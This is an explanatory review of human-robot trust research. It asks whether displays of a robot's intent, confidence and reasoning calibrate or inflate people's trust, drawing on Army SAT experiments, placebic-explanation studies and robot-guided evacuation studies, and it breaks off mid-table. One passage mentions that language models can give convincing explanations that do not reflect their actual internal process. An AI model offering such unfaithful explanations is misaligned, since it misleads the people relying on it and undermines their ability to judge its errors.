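# Does Robot Transparency Calibrate Human Trust or Inflate It?

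## What trust, reliance and transparency mean when the partner is a robot

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people work with, teach and supervise robots, and much of the research concerns how people depend on them. A robot is useful only if people let it do its job, but it can do harm if they let it continue with a task it has misunderstood. Robot transparency is one proposed remedy. The robot shows a person what it is about to do, how sure it is or why it chose an action, so the person can decide whether to step in. Researchers disagree about whether such displays help people judge a robot more accurately or make them trust it more regardless of its quality.

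In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a robot learns to tidy a room by watching a person sort objects into bins according to a rule that only the person knows. Each time the person selects an object, the robot predicts which bin it will go into and signals the prediction, for instance by turning its gaze towards that bin. A slower turn means lower confidence. Suppose the person picks up a chipped mug that belongs in the repair bin, and the robot quickly turns its gaze to the rubbish bin. An attentive teacher sees that the robot is confident in the wrong rule and demonstrates with a few more mugs. A teacher who trusts the robot too much has already stopped watching, so the robot repeats the error with every later mug. A teacher who trusts it too little keeps demonstrating a rule it has already learned, or interrupts it when it is sorting correctly.

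Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the underlying problem as a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. In the experiment in *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), teachers chose which part of a task to re-teach, and the right answer was known. The researchers trained a robot arm on five expert demonstrations of each task so that it was uncertain about either the start or the end. Participants then guided the arm by hand through a cleaning task. In one version, a monitor displayed the arm's uncertainty as a percentage; in another, inflatable bags swelled as the uncertainty rose. On a second pass, participants re-taught only the stretch where they believed the arm was unsure. But an arm can be certain and wrong, and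 a teacher who relies only on the percentage will then skip the stretch that most needs teaching.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude in which a person expects the robot to do what the task needs. Most later work adapts the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust arises only when the person depends on the agent for something.

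Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is an intention and so a step closer to behaviour than an attitude. Lee and See acknowledged that this was the most widely used definition at the time but did not adopt it. They used a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They placed trust at the attitude stage, arguing that using the word for intentions or behaviour confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other things that also influence behaviour.

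*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) finds no consensus on a definition of trust. One of the prevalent definitions it cites describes trust as a kind of reliance, which is the confusion Lee and See wanted to avoid. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) still takes Lee and See's definition as a starting point.

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task or decision to a robot, or acting on its advice. Compliance is narrower and means the share of a robot's recommendations that a person follows. People who trust a robot tend to rely on it, but either can occur without the other. Someone late for work may leave a robot to clear the kitchen even though they expect it to break a glass. Lee and See point to operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

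In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and made several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to comply with its requests. Compliance depended instead on the request, for example on whether its effects were reversible. Questionnaires and compliance rates would therefore have led to different conclusions about how much the faults damaged trust.

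Papers differ on where they draw the line between reliance and compliance, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, instead treats reliance as how many sources a person consults. By that definition, an operator who consults only the robot but seldom carries out its suggestions has high reliance and low compliance. One who also reads the intelligence reports and then mostly follows the robot has low reliance and high compliance. A display might therefore change how much people consult a robot without changing how often they follow its suggestions, or the reverse.

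### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which later authors usually call "undertrust". *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) expresses the same idea in probabilities by comparing the robot's real chance of success with the person's estimate of it. If the tidying robot chooses the right bin 80 percent of the time, a person who expects 95 percent overtrusts it and one who expects 60 percent undertrusts it.

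Trust that matches capability only on average is not enough, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to the right part of the machine or the right moment. Someone with high functional specificity trusts the robot with books but not with crockery, while someone with high temporal specificity trusts it less on an evening when the light is bad.

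Few people are likely to have the right level of trust in a robot when they first work with it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses "calibrated" only for trust that people have corrected over repeated encounters, and so treats calibration as both a process and a state.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described misuse of automation as overreliance on it, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. They described disuse as neglect or underuse of automation, which false alarms commonly cause. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effect on the people doing it. For a single decision, overreliance means accepting the robot's action or advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance can be active or passive. Chen and colleagues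 distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine despite signs that it is mistaken, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert.

Lee and See illustrate both failures with automated systems that are not robots. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit of automation. Researchers who study robots borrowed this vocabulary from work on ships, aircraft and factories, and it fits robots reasonably well.

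### The outcomes of a single decision

Chen and colleagues describe the possible outcomes when a machine proposes something and a person accepts or overrides it. They combine Parasuraman and Riley's terms with those of signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements. In their scheme, a "false alarm" means that the person accepted bad advice, not that the robot raised an alarm. The last column applies the scheme to the tidying robot.

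| Robot | Person | Type of use | Detection term | In the tidying case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit | The mug goes to the repair bin |
| Right | Overrides | Disuse | Miss | The person moves a mug that the robot had placed correctly |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm | The mug goes out with the rubbish |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects well | Proper disuse | Correct rejection | The person rescues the mug and puts it in the repair bin |
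| Wrong | Overrides and corrects badly | Error | Error | The person rescues the mug and puts it with the recycling |

According to Chen and colleagues, a transparent interface should produce high rates of proper use and proper disuse and make the other outcomes less common. The bottom row is easy to forget because most discussion of trust ends once the person has noticed the mistake, but repairing a mistake takes a different skill from noticing it. A display of low confidence may prompt someone to take over from a robot without showing them what to do instead. This hardly matters in the tidying case, where the person knows the sorting rule, but a rescue worker who overrules a search robot may be no better than the robot at locating the victims.

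Chen and colleagues also label proper use and proper disuse as "calibrated trust", which is a little generous, because a person who accepts all of the robot's advice will show proper use whenever the robot is right. Judgement can be distinguished from habit only over a series of decisions that includes both good and bad advice.

Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations and 80 of them are right. One person accepts them all and gets 80 hits and 20 false alarms. A second person knows that the robot is right 80 percent of the time, but not which times, and overrides one recommendation in five at random. On average, this person gets 64 hits and catches only 4 of the 20 errors. Even if all 4 corrections succeed, that makes 68 good outcomes, fewer than the first person gets. A third person overrides only the 20 wrong recommendations. The second and third people have the same compliance, 80 percent,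 and both may have a perfectly accurate view of the robot's overall reliability, but only the third has some way of telling when the robot is wrong.

### What a robot can show

Transparency covers anything a robot shows about its intent, confidence or reasoning so that a person can understand and predict its behavior. These kinds of information serve different purposes. Chen and colleagues sort similar information into the three levels of their SAT model.

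Intent is what the robot is doing or about to do. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator can see that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it is a sign of trouble if the operator understands that the robot is supposed to be flying back to base.

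Confidence is how sure the robot is, and it can vary while the robot's intent stays the same. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) deals with robots that show a person how they will carry out a task and then learn from the person's corrections. Such a robot may plan a path that avoids the table when the person wants it to pass over the table. A robot that has learned to avoid the table from many corrections would show the same path as one that is more or less guessing. The person would need to see how confident each robot is to know which one still needs teaching.

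Reasoning is why the robot chose the action, and its value depends on what the person already knows. In another of Lyons's examples, a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows that someone has compromised the ground sensors can take manual control, but only if they also know that the robot uses those sensors. But Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that language models can give convincing explanations that don't reflect what went on inside the system.

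Robots can communicate all this through written text, speech, a screen or projection, lights, sounds, touch and their own movement. Mazzola and colleagues use "legibility" for movement that makes the robot's intention clear, as when an arm exaggerates its reach towards one object and away from its neighbour. Habibian and colleagues suggest matching the channel to the content. A planned path is continuous, so it suits a visual display, while uncertainty about one point along the path arises only occasionally, so it suits a sound or a vibration at the wrist.

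The choice of channel can also change how people feel about a display without changing how much they learn from it. In an experiment by Diehl and colleagues (2020), reported by Habibian and colleagues, people watched simulated robot movements either on a screen or in augmented reality, which overlays images on the real scene, and tried to identify the erroneous ones. They preferred augmented reality and found it more natural, but their error rates were the same with both.

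### Diagnostic information

A display is useful to the person facing those 100 recommendations when it is diagnostic, meaning that it differs between the times the robot is right and the times it is wrong. If the robot shows 90 percent confidence when it has the right bin and 40 percent when it has the wrong one, the person can tell which recommendations to check, but a display of 90 percent for every object doesn't help them decide.

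Information can be true and relevant without being diagnostic. Saying that a robot is right 80 percent of the time would correct somebody who expected 95 percent, but it would not help the random overrider find the 20 errors. Lyons also proposes a display in which the search robot reports that its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in mountainous terrain. The operator can then send a different machine or a human party, or let the robot continue, knowing that it may miss someone. This warning is useful because only some searches take place in mountains. If it appeared on every mission, operators would soon ignore it.

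Researchers hold three main views of how transparency affects people's trust in robots. The first is that it calibrates trust, so that people who can see a robot's plans, uncertainty and reasons come to rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The second is that it inflates trust or reliance, raising them more than is justified by any improvement in the robot or in people's ability to tell its good advice from its bad. The third is that the effect depends on whether people can check the robot. The same display may improve the judgement of someone who can test it against the task, but only reassure someone who cannot.

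## The view that transparency calibrates trust

An operator who cannot see what a robot is doing, or why, can judge it only by its past record, which does not help identify one bad decision among several good ones. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which operators doubted automated systems because they could not follow what the systems were doing or why. Other operators trust the system too much and stop checking it. People who hold that transparency calibrates trust think both problems arise because operators lack the facts to judge each action on its merits, and that a display can supply those facts.

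The argument is most persuasive when the person and the machine have different information. A 2018 review of US Army research, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, gives the example of software that plans a mission around three constraints. The operator may know from an intelligence report, which the software cannot use, that one of the constraints no longer matters. If the display lists the constraints, the operator can tell the software to drop that one. If it shows only the finished plan, the operator may never learn that a better one was available. Listing the constraints helps here even if it doesn't make the operator more confident in the software.

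### The SAT model

The most developed version of this view is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues devised for people who supervise military robots and planning software, both of which they call "agents". The model builds on the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided a person's awareness of a changing situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model sets out what a display must contain for a person to perceive and understand what the agent is doing and project what it will do next.

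The messages below are invented, for a robot that carries supplies to an infantry squad.

| SAT level | What the display covers | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Going to the rally point by the east track" |
| 2 | Reasons for the action, and the constraints on it | "East track chosen: west bridge too weak for this load" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | "Arrival in 20 minutes, 30 percent battery left; ground past the ridge not yet surveyed" |

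Each message allows a different correction. A soldier who reads the first can see that the robot is going to the wrong rally point. A soldier who reads the second and knows that engineers reinforced the bridge yesterday can send the robot the shorter way. The third helps a soldier who needs the supplies in ten minutes, because the robot may have a sound plan and good reasons for it and still arrive too late to help the squad.

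Displays of this kind can use graphics instead of written messages. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which a proposed route appears as a dashed line and turns solid once the operator approves it. They also describe a proposal for icons representing a group of unmanned vehicles, in which a bigger icon means the vehicle can arrive sooner and a more opaque icon means it is better equipped for the job. An operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

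In Endsley's account, each kind of awareness builds on the one before, but the SAT levels do not have to. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. But most of the experiments add the levels in order, so they cannot show how seeing the likely outcome would affect an operator who had not also seen the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues set out a causal chain from the display to better performance. The right information makes the agent more transparent, so the operator understands how reliable it is and what affects its reliability. Trust then comes to match that reliability, the operator makes better decisions about when to accept or override, and the team performs better. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may misread the display, or read it correctly and trust the robot just as much as before. Researchers who record only the display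 and the final performance cannot tell whether trust affected the result.

Summaries of the model often leave out the same report's warning that greater transparency won't necessarily raise trust. The report predicts high trust in a perfectly reliable agent, moderate trust in a somewhat unreliable one and low trust in an unreliable one, so revealing more about a poor agent should make people trust it less. The view can therefore be tested by checking whether the same kind of display raises trust in a good robot and lowers it in a bad one.

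### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the model is an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students each played the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software planner recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. The planner was not a robot, but its plans determined what the simulated robots would do.

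Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the planner's reasoning, and the third also added a forecast of the outcome and its uncertainty, using text, the appearance of the vehicles on the map and a pie chart. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received this information separately, so they could catch the planner's mistakes. Someone who ignored it and always chose Plan A would have been right in five of every eight missions, or 62.5 percent.

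Performance improved as the display became fuller. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, report that participants accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones with the two fuller displays than with the basic one.

The fall in both kinds of error matters more than the overall improvement. Suppose an operator with the basic display follows four of the five good recommendations and two of the three bad ones, making five correct choices in eight missions. If a fuller display only made this operator more trusting, they might follow all eight recommendations, but they would gain one correct choice and lose another, still making five. To follow more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad, the operator has to tell them apart, so reassurance alone cannot have reduced both kinds of error.

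*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) criticises the design because participants had to pick one of the two plans. They could not alter a plan or reject both, so choosing Plan B might mean only that it looked less bad than Plan A. The design also made correction easy, because anyone who rejected a wrong Plan A automatically got the better plan, whereas a real operator who overrules a planner has to come up with an alternative. The experiment therefore shows that the fuller displays helped people notice bad advice, but it does not show whether they would help people correct it.

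### The objection that trust rose while accuracy stayed the same

Participants in this experiment also reported more trust as the display showed more information, which is the main objection to treating the experiment as evidence of calibration. The planner was wrong in three of the eight missions with every display. If trust should match what an agent can do, it is hard to see why a fuller display should have raised it, and a critic can say that participants mistook a more informative planner for a better one.

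One reply is that the planner had become more useful even though it was no more accurate. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's goals, and the participants achieved theirs more often when they could see the planner's reasons and forecasts. Similarly, a colleague who makes as many mistakes as before is safer to work with if others can now see those mistakes. The 2018 review adds that displaying uncertainty can raise trust even in a less reliable agent, because people come to trust its ability to recognise its own limits.

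The reply is partly right, but the participants were rating the planner, not the partnership. According to the same review, their trust in the planner's ability to suggest and make decisions rose, though that ability had not changed. If this was a mistake, it did no harm while the display exposed the errors. It could do harm later if the operator became too busy to read the display but kept trusting the planner as much.

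It is harder to say whether the rise in trust was a mistake at all. A score on a trust questionnaire does not translate into an expected success rate, so it cannot show whether participants thought the planner was right half the time or nine times in ten. They may have trusted it too little with the basic display, in which case the rise was a correction. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that transparency calibrates reliance but weak evidence that it calibrates trust. Better evidence about trust would come from cases where people performed better without trusting the agent more, or where a fuller display made them trust a poor agent less. The Army's later experiments include some cases of each kind.

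### Better choices without more trust

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied a simulated agent that helped people defend a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. Participants again chose between two plans, but the researchers separated uncertainty from the rest of the forecast. Participants saw the plan with its reasons, then with a forecast added, then with the uncertainty added as well. The researchers also redesigned the screen, moving most of this information into a panel of text and sliding bars below the map.

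Participants made the most correct choices when the display included uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues report that the gain was clearest in correct rejections and that correct acceptances followed the same trend.

Accounts of the effect on trust differ in detail. Barnes and colleagues found no significant gain in trust from showing uncertainty. Chan reports that participants trusted the agent most to put information together when the display included uncertainty, but trusted it most to make decisions when the display showed the forecast without the uncertainty. This pattern is fairly sensible, because someone who learns that an agent is unsure has reason to trust its decisions less but not to doubt its grasp of the facts.

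People also seem to have disliked working with uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and colleagues evaluated an interface built on the model and found that adding uncertainty to the display appeared to reduce usability but improved performance. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), they likewise warn that showing uncertainty may harm usability and trust. Since people made better decisions with a display they seemed to find harder to use, transparency probably doesn't work by making them feel good about the machine.

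The research on a robotic squad member is less helpful here, although it is closer to robotics. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose 2017 experiment the 2018 review describes, simulated a small ground robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot through icons on a display. Each participant used four versions:

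- The plainest showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it perceived of its surroundings and of the squad.
- The next added the main motive behind its current action, such as saving time or saving resources.
- A fuller version added the resources it expected to use and its expected arrival time.
- The fullest added faint halos around some icons to mark uncertain information.

During the mission, participants answered questions about the robot. They understood its reasoning and predicted its actions better when the display included the forecast than when it showed only the plan and the motive. Trust was also highest with the forecast. The effects were modest. Eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for, was between 0.06 and 0.07 for understanding and prediction and just under 0.10 for trust. Adding uncertainty to the display improved none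 of these scores, and trust fell slightly but not significantly.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency*, summarized user tests of the squad robot and the vehicle planner as showing that people calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased. The planner results support this summary, but it is too strong for the squad robot, at least judging by the 2017 experiment. Participants in that experiment understood the robot better and trusted it more, but they had no series of good and bad recommendations to accept or reject, so the experiment could not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

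*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a summary of two SAT studies, reports that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. This fits the calibration view, since trust that rose with every added item would look like inflation. But trust could also level off because people ignored the last item. That seems more likely in the squad experiment, because the halos did not improve participants' understanding either.

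### A case in which trust fell

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest case of transparency lowering trust. The study examined complacency, the habit of accepting an automated system's decisions without checking them. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, software called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route. RoboLeader was right 66 percent of the time. The commander sent messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared, so an attentive participant could identify the bad suggestions.

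The participants were also watching several camera feeds for threats around the convoy and answering questions about the situation. Of the 76 people recruited for the first experiment, 60 completed it. Three of the other 16 fell asleep during the session.

Each participant received one kind of message throughout. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also saw the reason, for example "Dense Fog ahead". A third saw the reason and how old the information was, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

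Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer bad suggestions and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, without reporting a heavier workload. According to the 2018 review, they also trusted RoboLeader less, although Wright and colleagues had predicted they would trust it more. The warning in the original SAT report would lead one to expect this lower trust, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

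The third group's results fit this view less well. These participants also saw the age of the information, which should have been useful because fog reported an hour ago may have lifted. They were about as complacent as participants who saw no reason at all, and they chose worse routes and reported more trust than the group that saw only the reason. The researchers had expected extra information to become harmful past a certain point, but they had expected it to lower trust. They attributed the harm to ambiguity, since participants may not have known how to interpret a bare "1 hour".

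This report uses "transparency" to refer to what the robot shows, which makes the claim that transparency calibrates trust more useful to a designer and easier to test. A defender of that claim could say that an ambiguous message is not transparent, and Chen and colleagues do define transparency by whether the interface enables the operator to comprehend the agent. But if a display counts as transparent only when people understand it, no display that misleads people can count as evidence against the claim that transparency helps.

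In a second experiment the map also marked hazards on the alternative route, so participants could compare the two routes for themselves. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on complacency overall. The participant's own tendency towards complacency, measured by questionnaire, mattered more. When the messages included reasons, people with a low tendency did better than people with a high one. According to the 2018 review, the reasons hurt the high-tendency group more than they helped anyone. One explanation is that a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead" helps most when people have no other way to judge the suggestion, and adds little once the map shows the hazards on both routes.

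### Trust built by reliability and trust built by transparency

In every experiment so far in which people accepted or rejected advice, the agent was equally accurate whatever the display. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study in which Hussein and colleagues varied both the reliability and the transparency of a simulated swarm of drones. When trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability, participants relied on the swarm more and rejected fewer of its recommendations overall. When trust came mainly from transparency, they correctly rejected more bad recommendations and performed better on the task.

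This comparison suggests that people's reasons for trusting a robot affect how they use it. Someone who trusts a swarm because it has usually been right has little reason to examine its next recommendation, whereas someone who trusts it because they can follow its reasoning is still looking at that reasoning when it goes wrong. A rise in trust would then be less worrying if transparency had caused it, which answers the objection about Mercado's experiment better than the claim that the planner had earned more trust. Eloy and colleagues cite other studies that agree in part, finding that people can rely too much on an agent that is reliable but not transparent. People who reject more recommendations of every kind will also reject more bad ones, so rejecting more bad recommendations doesn't by itself show better judgment. But the participants' performance also improved, which suggests that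 they chose their rejections well.

Wright has also worked with reliable and unreliable versions of a robot. Innovation Toronto's *What Does It Take for a Human to Trust a Robot*, a reposted news item, reports that participants rated the unreliable version as less likeable, intelligent and safe. Wright suggested that in-depth information might offset some of the effects of unreliability in particular tasks, but said that researchers still need to find out which tasks call for it. The lower ratings give the calibration view only indirect support, because they show that people noticed the robot's failings but not that a display helped them do so.

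### What transparency costs the operator

Chen and colleagues expected a fuller display to increase the operator's workload because there is more to read. They thought designers could offset part of the increase by having the software do work that the operator would otherwise do mentally, such as estimating the chance that a plan will succeed. If they were wrong about that, transparency could undermine the calibration it is meant to improve, because an overloaded operator is more likely to accept whatever the robot proposes.

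The Army's experiments are mostly reassuring about whether transparency adds work or delay. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in self-reported or objectively measured workload, and participants took no longer to respond. Workload did not differ between the four displays for the squad robot either. With the redesigned planner display, participants who saw more information took longer to decide but did not report working harder. The extra seconds may be harmless when someone is planning the defence of a base, but not when their robot is about to drive into a ditch.

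Other research gives more mixed results. Chan reviews a 2014 study by Helldin in which people classified targets with the help of software. More transparency improved their performance but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The fullest display contained far more information than the others, and participants thought that more training would have made them faster. In another 2014 experiment, displays showed what unmanned vehicles could do and how autonomously they were acting, and transparency lowered both workload and performance. Chan nevertheless concludes that performance improves when agents are more transparent and that only the effects on workload and response time are inconsistent. The claim about performance is slightly overstated, because performance fell in the second experiment, and much of the evidence for the claim comes from the laboratory that devised the SAT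 model.

Part of the inconsistency probably comes from how hard the displays are to read. Eloy and colleagues studied 19 teams, each with two students and a software adviser, that decided where to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. They expected explanations to reduce mental effort, reasoning that people work harder while they are unsure whether to trust a recommendation. Explanations affected trust but not mental demand. The same paper describes Miller's proposal that the agent show only what people can take in quickly while the team is working, and save fuller explanations for the review after the mission, when nobody has to act on them at once.

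## The view that transparency inflates trust

Those who hold that transparency inflates trust doubt Miller's assumption that people who have time to read an explanation will weigh its content. They think an explanation works mainly as persuasion, because people go along with a request more readily when it comes with a reason, and few ask whether the reason is good.

Inflation is a rise in trust that the display itself causes. A weaker claim is that people may already trust a robot too much before it explains anything, and that a display may fail to lower that trust. Such a failure would count against the calibration view without being inflation. The evidence that people start out trusting some robots too much is considerably stronger than the evidence that explanations make them trust robots more than they should.

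### Requests with empty reasons

The idea goes back to an experiment at a copying machine at the City University of New York. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe how an experimenter approached 120 people about to use the machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but adds no information, since everyone uses a copying machine to make copies. The researchers called this "placebic" information, and later writers call such a statement a placebic explanation.

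The empty reason should have worked no better than the bare request if people were listening to the content, and as well as the real reason if they were following a habit of granting favours that come with reasons. The result depended on the size of the favour, which was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person and big if the experimenter had more.

| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
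|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, although with groups of 15 or 16 the gap between 60 and 93 percent is only five people. For a big favour, the empty reason had no effect. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to pay attention once agreeing takes effort. Anyone who applies the study to robots has to consider both results. The big-favour result suggests that an empty explanation should lose its power when following the robot could leave a person worse off.

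Even the result in the top row is in doubt. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication in the same journal, did not reproduce it in two further experiments at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people. In another of its experiments, people complied less when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick, so they were evidently judging the reason.

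### Explanations from software

The next steps in the argument rely on studies of software advisers, because researchers have run few comparable experiments with robots. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which university students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, including when the aid did not deserve them.

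This result fits the inflation view better than the copying machine study does, because the explanation gave people a relevant fact about the aid. That fact made them distrust the aid less, even when the aid was bad and distrust was justified. Knowing why an aid makes errors helps people catch one only if they can recognise the cause in the slide in front of them, and otherwise it only makes them more willing to forgive the errors.

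*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied Langer's design to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that did not affect the result too much. At lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read what the app supposedly calculated from those details and how certain it was of each recommendation.

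Four of the ten people given placebic explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given real ones, but nobody in the group without explanations did. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine given placebic explanations and all ten given real ones. The result hardest to reconcile with the calibration view is that eight people in the placebic group felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results, compared with six in the group given real explanations.

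With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing them statistically. One of the placebic messages also made a claim about the outcome, telling people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason was worthless, but the claim was directly relevant to whether the mother should put up with salad, and all four people who chose the salad mentioned wanting the best result for her. They may have been responding to a claim they had no way to check, rather than to the mere form of a reason.

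Other research on software suggests the same thing. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people who read long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are small, and they don't establish whether explanations increase trust or people who already trust the AI prefer explanations. But they suggest how inflated trust could sustain itself, since a person whose trust has risen is less likely to look at the evidence that would lower it.

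### Following a bad guide out of a fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire emergency in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the best-known demonstration of overtrust in a physical robot. Each of 26 participants first followed a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. When a smoke alarm went off minutes later, the robot pointed the way out, and all 26 followed its directions.

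In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. On its bad runs, the robot went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. While participants sat behind a closed door reading a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The robot, now lit with red LEDs, directed people to an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

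The team also tried worse failures on a few more people. In one version, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 people in all versions, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three used the marked exit.

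The experiment does not show an effect of explanation, because the robot gave no reasons and no group met a robot that did. It shows how much people may rely on a robot before it has said anything about itself, at least when an alarm is ringing. All 26 participants followed the robot, so a reason or a display could only have lowered that number or left it unchanged. Robinette's team argued for a kind of transparency. The paper concludes, in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning.

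### Giving a reason after a mistake

People are less forgiving of a robot on a computer screen, but an explanation can restore some of their trust. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had a robot lead online participants to a meeting room in a virtual office before an alarm sounded. During the alarm, 71 percent followed the robot if it had taken a direct route to the room, but only 24 percent did if it had taken a detour. Significantly more followed the robot that had taken a detour if it displayed the message "This exit is closer" during the alarm. The exit was about as far away as the marked one, and participants did not try to check the claim.

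An empty speech bubble in the same place produced no significant rise, so the message did more than draw attention to the robot. However, the analysis left out people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so it may overstate how well such messages work on people who are barely paying attention.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of the inflation view with a robot, though a simulated one, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. They recruited 240 people online and assigned 60 to each of four messages. The robot first led participants in a figure of eight around office cubicles to a meeting room. Then an emergency began, with a countdown on the screen. The robot waited at the door and pointed right, while a crowd of animated people ran left. Participants could follow either or look for another way out.

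All four messages began with "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three of them also included a reason. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment in which the robot displayed no message.

| Reason given | Followed the robot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No message at all | 7 of 59 | 11.9% |
| Request without a reason | 13 of 59 | 22.0% |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25.0% |
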